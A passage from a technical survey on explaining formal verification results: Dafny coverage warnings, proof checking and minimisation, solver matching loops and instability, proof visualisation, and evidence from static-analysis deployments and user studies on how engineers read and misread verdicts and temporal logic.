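Dafny programmers specify each routine with preconditions, which the caller must satisfy, and postconditions, which the routine guarantees. Dafny verifies each routine separately, relying only on the specifications of the routines it calls. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) describe adding core-based coverage to Dafny at Amazon. They call an element covered if some change to it could make verification fail, and uncovered if no change could.

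Their first example is Find, a routine with a specification but no code yet. It should search part of a list for a given number and return the number's position. Its postcondition requires this position to lie strictly between the limits "beg" and "end". Another routine calls Find on the list [42, 43] with the limits 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no result can satisfy the postcondition, and anything follows from it. Dafny therefore accepts the assertion that the number at the returned position is 45, which isn't in the list. With coverage switched on, Dafny warns that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions".

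The second example is BinSearch, a binary search with the precondition that its list is sorted. Here Dafny checks only that the code never reads outside the list, which holds even if the list is unsorted, so it reports the precondition as unnecessary. The statements that return the answer are also uncovered, so the routine could return any number and still pass.

| Uncovered element | Meaning | Example |
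|---|---|---|
| Goal | The pass is vacuous | The assertion after the call to Find |
| Assumption | The proof doesn't need it | The sorted list in BinSearch |
| Program statement | The specification doesn't constrain it, or the program never reaches it | The return statements in BinSearch |

A programmer who took the warning about BinSearch literally would delete the precondition that the list is sorted. It is better to add the missing postcondition, that the returned position is the right one, because the proof then needs the precondition. The warning about Find also appears away from the mistake, at the assertion rather than at the faulty postcondition. According to the Dafny project's guide to the feature, the verification log lists the elements each proof used, so the programmer can look there for the contradiction.

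#### How the labels work

Dafny translates programs into Boogie, a simpler language for verification, and Boogie produces the formulas for the solver. Tomb and Joshi give each statement a label L and a new true-or-false variable v_L. The formulas then change as follows:

- An assumption P becomes v_L → P, so the solver can use P only if v_L is true.
- An assertion P becomes v_L and P, so the solver has to prove v_L as well as P.

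The tool separately gives the solver the fact that v_L is true, under the label L. If an assertion's label is missing from the core, the solver proved v_L without using that fact. Since nothing else in the formulas implies v_L, this happens only if the assumptions contradict each other or the program never reaches the assertion.

An intermediate assertion is first a goal to prove and then a fact that later proofs can use. The tool tracks these two roles separately because an assertion may be covered as a goal and still be useless in later proofs.

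#### What coverage costs

Tomb and Joshi tested the feature on two Amazon cryptography projects, a non-public project and Dafny's standard library:

| Project | Goals | Change in total time | Change in median time per goal | Failed proofs, without → with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption SDK | 2,122 | +40% | +1% | 2 → 4 |
| Material Providers Library | 4,981 | +66% | +3% | 1 → 2 |
| Non-public project | 11,042 | +73% | −4% | 3 → 15 |
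| Standard library | 4,647 | +20% | +6% | 0 → 7 |

The total rises much more than the median because a few very hard proofs account for most of the extra time. Without the fastest and slowest 1% of proofs, the average increase was between 3% and 9%. A team whose proofs are all small would hardly notice the increase.

The failed proofs are a bigger obstacle. Tomb and Joshi also ran two of the projects five times with harmless changes, such as different variable names, a different order of declarations and a new random seed for the solver. With coverage on, failures rose from 18 to 85 in the non-public project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library. The 85 failures are about 0.15% of the roughly 55,000 proof attempts, but one failed proof can hold up a release. They conclude that coverage may be hard to introduce where proofs are already fragile but is unlikely to make solid proofs fragile.

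#### What the warnings found

The four projects produced just over 700 warnings, which Tomb and Joshi classified:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or other assumption | 270 |
| Unnecessary intermediate assertion | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Impossible case in a proof or specification | 40 |
| Intended proof by contradiction | 31 |
| Deliberate "assume false", which skips a difficult proof | 17 |
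| Run-time test of something already proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

The 69 warnings about Dafny's axioms were the most serious. Dafny adds these axioms to every program to describe things like computer memory, and the ones about newly created objects contradicted each other. A contradiction like this can make a false statement pass, and it would be very hard to find by reading the program. All 69 warnings were in the Material Providers Library, whose programmers had done nothing wrong. Dafny's developers have since corrected the axioms.

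More than three-quarters of the warnings were about unnecessary assumptions and assertions, which are usually harmless leftovers. Programmers add hints until a proof succeeds and rarely go back to remove those that didn't help. *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (Grov, Cameron and McGregor, 2017) presents a tool that deletes such hints from Dafny programs one at a time and re-verifies the program after each deletion. On 252 programs, it could remove 88% of the hints. An unnecessary hint is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, but an unnecessary precondition deserves a closer look because it may mean that a postcondition is missing, as in BinSearch.

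#### Comparison with smoke tests

Before it had coverage, Boogie had a feature called smoke testing, which inserts the assertion "false" at various points in a program and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the program never reaches that point.

Only the non-public project allowed a meaningful comparison. There, smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings and coverage gave 78. Smoke testing also took about 30% longer and needed 3.5 times as much solver work. Its warnings referred to the generated Boogie code rather than the Dafny program, and Tomb and Joshi did not classify them because there were so many.

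That doesn't show how many of the 2,897 smoke-test warnings were real problems. Of the 78 coverage warnings, 48 were about unnecessary assumptions and assertions, which smoke tests can't detect, so only about 30 are comparable with the 2,897. The main advantage of coverage is that a programmer can read 78 warnings in an afternoon.

Smoke testing has the advantage, in principle, of exposing the contradiction even when the solver would have used the goal if it were available. Asking the solver to prove "false" is the same as first deleting "not ok" from the gate's constraints.

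#### Missed and unwanted warnings

Coverage can miss a vacuous pass in two ways. First, the solver may return a non-minimal core that includes the goal even though the proof didn't need it. Tomb and Joshi said they had not seen this cause problems in practice, but they had not measured how close their cores were to minimal. Second, the solver may return a minimal core that includes the goal even though another minimal core doesn't, as with the gate. Minimising the core would solve only the first problem.

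In a proof by contradiction, the programmer assumes the opposite of what she wants to prove and derives something impossible. Dafny correctly warns about contradictory assumptions, but here the contradiction is intended. The programmer can silence the warning by marking the assertion with the attribute {:contradiction}. The attribute should be rare and have a comment, because it would also hide an accidental contradiction introduced by a later change.

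Other warnings are logically correct but shouldn't be followed. Solvers often apply a general rule, such as "every element of the list is positive", only when an expression of a certain form appears. A programmer may add an assertion just to supply that expression. The assertion doesn't contribute a fact to the proof, so it counts as uncovered, but the proof fails without it. Grov and colleagues' tool avoids this mistake because it re-verifies the program after each deletion.

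### When everything is covered and the specification is still weak

In *ProofPulse*, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) describe an editor extension they built on top of Dafny's coverage. It distinguishes elements that help prove a postcondition from those that only support other checks, such as whether a caller meets a precondition. It can also minimise cores by deletion. They tested it on 252 verified Dafny programs written by the language models GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Other researchers had already judged by hand whether the programs' specifications were strong.

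For postconditions, they report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1.00. But these figures describe how well the tool recognises *strong* postconditions, which were by far the more common kind. The results for weak ones are much less impressive:

| | Weak postconditions | Flagged | Missed | Strong postconditions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's own cores | 35 | 11 | 24 | 0 |
| Minimised cores | 34 | 13 | 21 | 0 |

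The tool was therefore always right when it flagged a postcondition as weak, but it missed about six in ten weak postconditions even with minimised cores, which helped only slightly.

The tool did better on unnecessary preconditions. With minimised cores, it found all 98 and also flagged six necessary ones. Its creators say that it always reports specifications containing "forall" as uncovered, even when the proof needs them, because the translation to the solver doesn't keep track of them. The precondition in BinSearch contains "forall". If Dafny's own warnings have the same limitation, the programmer would still see the warning about this precondition after adding the postcondition that makes the warning wrong.

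Better tracking would not detect the weak postconditions that the tool missed. An element is covered if *some* change to it could break the proof, but the proof may still pass after other changes. The repaired gate's only line, run = req and ok, is covered because changing it to run = req would violate G(run → ok), even though changing it to run = 0 would not. To detect that kind of weakness, an engineer needs a test like the one in *DafnyCert*, which looks for two programs that satisfy the same specification but give different results.

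## Reading long proofs and inconclusive results

A core lists the facts that a proof used but leaves out the argument that connects them. An engineer may want that argument because she doubts the tool's reasoning and needs to check every step, or because she wants to understand why the property holds. A proof that lets her check every step can be far too long for her to follow. After an inconclusive result, she has to find out why the search ended without a proof.

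### Checking a proof without reading it

Finding a proof can take a long search, and programs that search efficiently are complicated. Checking a finished proof is simpler, because each step only has to follow a fixed rule. A tool can therefore record its proof and send it to a small separate program called a proof checker. If the checker is correct and accepts the proof, a bug in the search can't have produced a wrong pass.

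*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters for tools that verify neural networks. These tools try to show that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, but they are complex, and their rounding errors could cause a wrong verdict. Anyone can confirm a "fails" verdict by running the counterexample through the network, but confirming a "holds" verdict requires a proof. In tests with the verifier Marabou, one of 180 queries about drone collision avoidance either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, and the researchers suspect numerical instability. They used Marabou's own checker, which is less independent than one from a separate team.

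A checked proof still covers only the model, here a network with ideal arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers.

### Why a tool returns no proof

After an inconclusive result, it is tempting to give the tool more time. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* leaves that until last. It is a guide to GNATprove, which verifies programs in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada. The guide recommends asking three questions in order:

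1. Is the property false? The mistake may be in the code or in the assertion. SPARK can execute assertions while a program runs, so the engineer can test them on typical inputs.
2. Is a fact missing? A precondition, a loop invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop) or the postcondition of another routine may be too weak.
3. Is the prover at its limit? Only now is it worth trying more time, a different prover or a proof by hand.

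The approval gate could fail at the second question even if its code is correct. Suppose it calls a routine, Approved, whose contract doesn't specify the result. GNATprove, like Dafny, relies only on the contract, so it can't prove run → ok. The engineer has to add a postcondition that the result equals the current value of ok. GNATprove sometimes suggests this kind of repair and names the variable the contract should mention.

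A good display can make a missing fact easier to spot. Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt built one for KeY, a Java verifier, in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026). KeY may apply thousands of rules during a proof, so the formula left at the end can look very different from what the engineer wrote. The new view translates the formula back and inserts it into the source code as "assume" lines for the available facts and "assert" lines for what remains to prove.

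One of their examples is a routine that sets array entries to zero up to a limit called "to". The unproved assertion requires the index j to be smaller than the array's length. The assumptions include j < to, but none relates this limit to the array's length, so the engineer can see which precondition she forgot.

GNATprove reports whether a prover reached a time limit or "gave up before completing the proof". More time can help only if the prover reached the limit. If it gave up, an internal rule stopped the search, so adding a lemma or trying another prover is a better choice. Automatic provers are often weak at multiplication and division, floating-point arithmetic and proofs that need induction.

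As a last resort, the engineer can add the unproved fact as an assumption or record a justification for accepting it. The check then no longer counts as a problem, even though it is still unproved. GNATprove lists these exceptions in its output files, and anyone who relies on the verdict should read them.

### Quantifiers and matching loops

Many inconclusive results come from quantifiers, which are statements about all values of some kind. According to *Sundance* (2026), quantifiers dominate the queries that program verifiers send to solvers. A solver can't try a general rule on infinitely many values, so it has to pick particular ones, which is called quantifier instantiation. Verifiers usually guide this choice with patterns, the forms of expression that trigger a rule.

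*A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) gives a small example:

```
forall x. f(x+1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

Suppose the pattern is f(x). The term f(0) matches it, so the solver applies the rule with x = 0 and gets f(1) > f(0). The new term f(1) also matches and gives f(2) > f(1), and then f(2) gives f(3) > f(2). So f(3) must be positive, which contradicts the last line, and the solver has its proof after three instantiations.

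Without the last line, the solver has no contradiction to find. The term f(3) leads to f(4), which leads to f(5), and so on. This is a matching loop, and the solver stops only when it reaches a preset limit and returns "unknown". A false property can therefore produce an inconclusive result instead of the counterexample the engineer would have expected.

#### The Axiom Profiler

An engineer can look for such loops by counting how often the solver applied each rule. *AltGr-Ergo, a Graphical User Interface for the SMT Solver Alt-Ergo* (2017) describes a display that colours the rules used most often red. In one run, the solver had used one lemma 1,322 times, more than twice as often as any other. A high count shows which rule may be causing a loop, but not what keeps triggering that rule.

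In *The Axiom Profiler*, Becker, Müller and Summers present a tool that also shows the causes. It reads a log from the solver Z3 and draws a graph in which each node is one instantiation, coloured by rule. Arrows lead from each instantiation to the ones it triggered. A long path with repeating colours suggests a matching loop, while a node with many outgoing arrows suggests a pattern that matches too much. The tool can also compare successive rounds of a suspected loop and explain how each round produces the term that starts the next.

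The paper's main example is a sorted-array query with only three general rules. Z3 performed about 5,000 instantiations before it returned "unknown". One rule defined the location after slot i as slot i+1, and its pattern matched any slot, so each use created a new slot and triggered the rule again. A narrower pattern reduced the total to about 1,400. Another rule matched every pair of slots, and letting Z3 rewrite that rule reduced the total to 152. A second loop remained, in which two rules triggered each other. This loop is hard to find by reading the rules, because the terms match the pattern only after the solver replaces part of them with an equal term.

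None of these repairs could have led to a proof. The sorting rule in the printed example guarantees only that each entry is at least as large as the next, but the goal requires one entry to be strictly larger. An array of equal numbers satisfies the rule but not the goal. An engineer who started with AdaCore's first question might have found this with a single test.

Becker and colleagues ran the Axiom Profiler on 34,159 solver files from the test suites of five verifiers. It flagged 51 files with long repeating paths. The researchers inspected these by hand and found 28 previously unknown matching loops: 13 in Why3, 10 in Viper, 5 in Dafny and none in F* or Nagini. That total is small for so many files, but experts had written and polished the test suites. The tool's developers did the inspection themselves, so the results don't show how well other engineers would manage. According to a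 project description on Ecosyste.ms, a newer tool, SMTscope, has replaced the Axiom Profiler and is about ten times faster.

### When a harmless edit breaks a proof

A solver repeatedly chooses which step to try next, and its choices can depend on details with no logical meaning, such as variable names or the order of the constraints. A harmless edit may therefore lead it to try different steps and run out of time. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) cites matching loops as one important cause.

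Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured the effect in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* by shuffling the order of assertions in solver queries, which produced 60,000 variants. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least as large as the mean, with 95% confidence. If some variants timed out, they instead tested whether the success rate was between 5% and 95%. They called a query "hard" if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it.

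| Source of queries | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard | Z3, random | Z3, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 6% | 9% | 8% | 29% |
| Symbolic execution | 9% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Solver competition | 6% | 12% | 5% | 14% |

The researchers acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one would give higher percentages. The differences between individual variants can be extreme. Some queries took negligible time in their best order, although one original query took nearly sixteen minutes.

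Large projects can have few or no unstable queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that all 363 queries were stable in one project using Verus, a verifier for Rust, and only 5 of 1,472 were unstable in another.

A post by the Dafny project demonstrates the problem using a deliberately fragile function that adds two rational numbers. If the programmer adds a line that computes x + y and never uses the result, the proof fails. The post recommends measuring difficulty in "resource units", a count of the solver's work that varies less than running time. Dafny can also repeat a proof with harmless changes like those that Tomb and Joshi made. An improved version of the function still failed in two of five attempts. After the programmer moved three steps of the argument into separate lemmas, all five attempts succeeded, and the resource units needed to verify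 the function fell from 303,000 to 243,000.

Limiting the facts available at each step can save much more. Another example in the post proves that the numbers from 0 to n add up to n(n+1)/2, using one fact for n = 0 and another for larger n. With both facts available throughout, the proof takes over a million units. It takes about 100,000 when each fact is available only in the case that needs it, because the solver has fewer useless steps to try.

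A mixture of passes and failures means something different in verification than in testing. Dafny's variants are logically equivalent, so one success in five attempts proves the property, assuming the solver is sound. The four failures are a sign that a later edit may break the proof, but they don't count against the verdict. An engineer learns much less from five failures, because the property could be false or merely hard to prove.

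The greater risk to trust is that the engineer gets used to timeouts. If they often follow harmless edits, she may raise the time limit without investigating, even after an edit that introduced a real bug. Evans and colleagues say this instability makes engineers more likely to avoid verification, but their experiments measured solvers rather than engineers.

### Following a finished proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or program builds a proof from tactics, which are commands that replace a goal with simpler goals. The goal state lists the goals that remain and the facts available to prove them. *An Extensible User Interface for Lean 4* (Nawrocki, Ayers and Ebner, 2023) describes the pane in which Lean displays this state. The pane updates as the reader moves the cursor through the proof and highlights what changed between steps. The reader can click on an expression to see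 its type or go to a definition.

Karunus, in *Lean/Coq/Isabel and Their Proof Trees*, uses a short proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s, where s ∩ t is the set of things that belong to both s and t. Its first half could run as follows:

| Tactic | What it does | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | s ∩ t = t ∩ s |
| ext x | Takes any x, since equal sets have the same members | x ∈ s ∩ t ↔ x ∈ t ∩ s |
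| apply Iff.intro | Splits "if and only if" into two directions | x ∈ s ∩ t → x ∈ t ∩ s; x ∈ t ∩ s → x ∈ s ∩ t |
| intro h1 | Assumes x ∈ s ∩ t and names this fact h1 | x ∈ t ∩ s; the second direction |
| rw [Set.mem_inter_iff, and_comm] at h1 | Rewrites h1 as "x ∈ t and x ∈ s" | Unchanged |
| exact h1 | Uses h1, which now means the same as the goal | The second direction |

The second half is the same with s and t swapped.

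Lean's pane displays roughly one row of this table at a time. Paperproof, a tool by Karunus and Anton Kovsharov, draws the whole history. The goals form a tree that forks at "apply Iff.intro", so the reader can see that the proof has two separate halves. The successive forms of h1 appear as a separate chain, and shaded boxes mark where each fact is available.

Trees become unwieldy for long proofs. *The Coq Proof Script Visualiser (coq-psv)* (2021) presents a tool that prints a list of proof states instead. In Lean, records of automatic searches can contain thousands of nodes, so the interface expands a branch only when the reader asks for it. An extension library, ProofWidgets, lets users add other displays, such as diagrams for algebra. For whole projects, *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a map that links the statements in a mathematical paper to their Lean counterparts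 and marks which proofs are complete.

### Whether proof displays help readers

The evidence from user studies is thin. Pfeifer and colleagues tested their KeY view on six verification experts, most of whom already knew KeY well. Each looked for a small fault in each of two similar versions of a 40-line Java program, first with the new view and then with the old one. All six found both faults, in an average of 9.8 minutes with the new view and 11.0 with the old.

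That difference depends on one participant, who took 1 minute with the new view and 12 with the old. Without this person, the new view was slower, at 11.6 minutes against 10.8. But the design favoured the old view, because participants were used to that view and had already seen the program when they tried it. The researchers draw no statistical conclusion from the times, but they do conclude that experts could understand the new view without instructions.

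*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 16 computer science students. The paper's tool links a written proof to a Lean version generated by a language model. The reader can choose a number and see every step worked out for it, or click a statement to see which steps it depends on. One theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime if x is an integer greater than 2. If the reader sets x to 2, x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the steps that fail.

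Each student studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and a chatbot, then answered questions from memory. The graders did not know which tool a student had used.

| Measure | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness of answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps put in the right place in a scrambled proof | 59.0% | 63.9% |
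| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The difference in correctness was statistically significant, but the difference in ordering was not. Students rated the worked examples most useful, slightly ahead of the links between steps. This suggests that engineers might also learn more from trying a proof on a concrete case than from a picture of its structure. However, the study used short algebraic proofs chosen to suit the tool, which are very different from the output of a program verifier.

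### Making machine-sized proofs smaller

Isac and colleagues worked on proofs that are too large for any of these displays. The proofs come from Marabou, which verifies neural networks whose neurons mostly output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Marabou splits the problem into cases according to which neurons have positive inputs, until each case contains only linear equations and bounds. The proof for a case is a list of weights. Multiplying the equations by these weights and adding them gives one equation that cannot hold within the bounds. Marabou also records lemmas, which are tighter bounds found during the search, but many of them turn out to be unnecessary.

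In their small example, the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ come from neurons and can't be negative. The question is whether y can be −1 or less. Marabou's method combines the equations into

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0

where f₁ is also a neuron's output and b₃ is a neuron's input. One lemma states that b₃ ≤ 0. With y ≤ −1 and no negative neuron outputs, the left side is at most −2, so it can't equal 0.

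Minimisation has two stages. The first finds the lemmas that the final contradiction depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. In the example, this removes one of two lemmas. The second stage checks whether the contradiction has enough slack to hold without a remaining lemma. Without the lemma about b₃, the original bound b₃ ≤ 1 applies, and the left side is at most −1. This is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be deleted too.

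The researchers tested the method on six collections of problems. Proof size here is the average number of lemmas and final cases:

| Collection | Proof size before | After | Change in checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-XU (drone collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 52,890 | −88% | +11% |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | −81% | +7% |
| CORA (image recognition) | 49,202 | 8,820 | −84% | +24% |
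| MAXLEAKY (wine classification) | 55,343 | 34,853 | −29% | −2% |
| Robotics (navigation) | 25,550 | 8,017 | −66% | +5% |
| SAFENLP (text classification) | 55,067 | 10,119 | −84% | +2% |

Most of the reduction came from the first stage. Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more problems. On ACAS-XU, 57 of 180 queries originally ran out of memory, compared with 11 after both stages.

These proofs are easier to store and check, but not easier to understand. Even after minimisation they contain between 8,000 and 53,000 parts on average, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could read them. A person could prove the claim in the small example in one sentence: the output is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so it can't be −1. The minimised proof is harder to follow because it still contains −f₁ + b₃, which is irrelevant to that argument. This expression remains because the method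 removes lemmas but keeps the original weights.

Making a proof clearer can also mean making it longer. The Dafny programmer who split her argument into lemmas added text, but according to the project's post, programs written this way tend to be easier to read. An engineer writing only for a proof checker can delete every step it doesn't need, but if a colleague will read the proof, she should keep a step such as "both terms are non-negative".

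## Getting engineers to act, and measuring whether an explanation helps

Engineers often receive a verdict while they are busy with something else, and nothing forces them to read its explanation. The best evidence on what makes them act comes from static analysers, which look for bugs in source code without running it. Coverity, Google and Facebook have given such tools to large numbers of programmers and published accounts of the results. A static analyser's warning corresponds to a "fails" verdict, although it may be a false alarm.

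### Reports that developers misunderstand

Coverity turned a research tool into a commercial product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), written by its developers, describes how programmers reacted to the tool's reports during sales visits. When the tool reported a write beyond the end of an array, one programmer wrongly answered that the C standard allows writing one place past the end. Another insisted that a loop always runs at least once. Most programmers were not so badly mistaken, but they commonly labelled a report false when they didn't understand it, instead of investigating.

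In Coverity's experience, programmers can easily start to ignore a tool when more than 30% of its reports are false. They also dismiss complicated true reports as false, which lowers their trust further. Confusing true reports can start the same cycle. Programmers may reject the whole tool if the first three or so reports are wrong.

Coverity abandoned some checks because their reports were hard to explain to users. For many years these included checks for concurrency errors, which depend on how parts of a program running at the same time interact, even though such errors were not especially difficult to find. Coverity kept adding sophisticated analysis to suppress false alarms, because users never have to follow the reasoning behind a report they don't see. Similarly, an engineer using a model checker doesn't have to follow the complicated reasoning that rules out impossible counterexamples,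 but she does have to work through a complicated property every time it fails.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a report on which developers take no positive action. This includes correct reports that nobody understands, but excludes incorrect ones that lead a developer to make the code more readable. Tricorder, the platform that shows analysis results during code review at Google, allows each check up to 10% effective false positives. A Google developer chose that limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to suit programmers and matches the limit for similar systems elsewhere.

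One of Google's checks shows how much wording can matter. It warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. The warning was right every time, because the programmer had used other placeholders, which the function ignores. The developers kept the check the same but changed its message to explain that only %s works, and the complaints stopped.

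### When the report arrives and who receives it

Facebook's Infer looks for crashes, memory errors and similar faults. Its developers first ran it every night on the company's whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), almost nobody acted on them, although the developers believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When the developers instead ran the same analysis on each code change and posted the results as review comments, programmers fixed over 70% of the reported issues.

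Facebook's programmers gave two reasons why reports were easier to act on during code review than from a nightly list. A nightly report interrupted other work, so they had to recall how the code worked, whereas during a review they already had the change in mind. Nightly reports also often went to someone not currently working on the code, while a review comment goes to the person who has just changed it. Review comments have to arrive quickly to keep these advantages, and Infer takes about 15 minutes on average.

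The age of the bugs is a third difference that could explain part of the increase. The nightly run covered old code, while the review comments normally covered only issues the change had introduced. An old bug has already survived testing and use, so it may matter less. In a survey at Google, programmers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. The increase at Facebook is far too large to be chance, but the published figures can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the bugs' age.

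Google had similar trouble with lists. In 2006 it put the results of FindBugs, an analyser for Java, on a dashboard that few programmers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings:

| Stage | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Total | 9,473 |
| Reviewed | 3,954 |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 |
| Fixed | 640 |

The engineers filed a bug report for 44% of the warnings they reviewed but fixed only 16%. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix, so a better explanation would not have helped.

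Early reports also save work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) puts the time to fix a defect at minutes if the programmer learns of it while writing the code, hours during review, and days once the code is in use. Part of that difference may be because defects found later are harder to fix.

A list of findings can work if reading it is somebody's job. Facebook's Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy flaws, sends each finding to different people depending on how reliable that kind of finding is. For the most reliable kinds, it comments on the code change, explaining how an attacker could exploit the flaw and referring to past incidents. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change. The rest go into a list that security engineers search during their reviews. In six months, Zoncolan's checks on code changes prevented 211 severe problems, and engineers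 found 122 more through the list. Engineers acted on about 80% of all its findings.

The reader's motivation matters too. Facebook released a checker for concurrency errors, the kind Coverity had found too hard to explain, after engineers asked for it. The engineers were converting part of the Android app to run several tasks at once and needed to find the errors this could introduce. Programmers fixed about half of the reported issues, which is below Infer's usual rate, but they said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to debug.

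The approval gate's counterexample should therefore appear in the review of the change that added the memory, and go to the designer who made that change. If the full verification takes all night, the team can run a quick search for short counterexamples during the review. That search should find the gate's shortest counterexample, which has only two steps.

### Making the fix easy to see

Google requires every check's message to include what the programmer should do. A check that stops compilation must report problems that are easy to understand and fix, produce no effective false positives and, if possible, offer a correction that a tool can apply. Before turning on a new check, Google's developers run it on the whole codebase and send each team corrections for the problems it finds. In a survey of programmers who received such corrections, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral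 and 2% objected.

In Google's code review, the author of a change can apply a suggested correction with one click. The reviewer can press "Please fix" to ask the author to fix the problem, and either of them can press "Not useful" to complain to the team responsible for the check. Each day in early 2018, reviewers pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic corrections, and people pressed "Not useful" 250 times. If a check attracts too many complaints, Google turns it off until its developers have improved it.

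A verification tool can also suggest corrections, but it should show what else they change. For example, a repair that makes the approval gate block every deployment satisfies G(run → ok), and a busy designer might accept it. If the tool also reports that approved code no longer runs, she has a reason to reject it.

Google's click data shows whether programmers act on a report, which is what a company needs to know before it pays for a tool, but not whether they were right to act. A report doesn't count as an effective false positive if it is a false alarm that leads a programmer to make a needless change, or if it leads her to introduce a new bug. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to give people cases with known answers.

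### Feeling sure and being right

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the common claim that people can read formal specifications to check what an autonomous system will do. The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game with rules written in a temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rules. Correct answers earned extra money.

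On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Wrongly judging a specification valid is the more dangerous mistake, because it means approving a system that can fail.

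Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, although they were particularly prone to overconfidence.

The researchers presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and found that the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Translating rules into English may therefore not solve the problem on its own. However, their text translated the formula symbol by symbol, whereas the Bosch explanations also named the conflicting requirements and components.

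Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested this on anyone except the papers' own authors.

### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied which mistakes people make. They used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions, then tested two more groups of students and 29 researchers with some experience of temporal logic. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped the team tell slips from misunderstandings.

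Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to more groups and over 3,000 answers in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group was 24 people from a research symposium and their colleagues, who were also asked about a version of the logic for runs that end. Another was 31 students who had only a textbook to learn from.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
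|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 31 students with only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. In every group, writing a formula was harder than reading one. Even the researchers got about three in ten formulas wrong.

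The mistakes follow patterns, and each of the common ones could mislead an engineer working on the approval gate.

The most common error in writing formulas was **leaving out G**. If an engineer writes run → ok instead of G(run → ok), the formula covers only the first step. The faulty gate then passes because it has no earlier approval to retain at that point.

The formula (not run) U ok, where U stands for "until", requires that no code runs before there is approval and that approval eventually arrives. About half of the students in the 2021 group missed the second requirement. An engineer who misses it will be puzzled when the property fails on an endless execution in which nobody approves anything and no code runs, and may well dismiss a correct verdict as a false alarm.

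**Expecting F to mean the first occasion.** Someone who wants code to run exactly once might write F(run and X G(not run)), which means that code runs at some step and never again. But this formula also allows code to run five times and then stop, because the part inside F is true at the fifth run. Four answers from the researchers in the 2021 group contained this error, in a question about a light that should be on in exactly one state.

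A model checker may not expose such mistakes because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, there is no counterexample to learn from if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. An explanation can help by showing the engineer what the formula allows. For each pass, a tool could display one run that the property accepts and a similar one that it rejects. If the property accepted a run in which unapproved code starts at step 2, the engineer would see that G was missing. The researchers suggest a similar exercise for future studies, in which people produce both kinds of run themselves.

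Changes to the language can prevent some errors. In Electrum, an extension of the modelling language Alloy, "after" refers to the next step and takes one formula. Some students wrote it between two formulas, as in ordinary English. The tool accepted this because it treated the space before "after" as "and", which gave the formula a different meaning. When the researchers reported the problem, Alloy's board agreed to stop treating spaces this way, so the mistake will produce an error message. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor, based on the catalogue of mistakes, for people learning the logic.

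### An explanation that improved decisions

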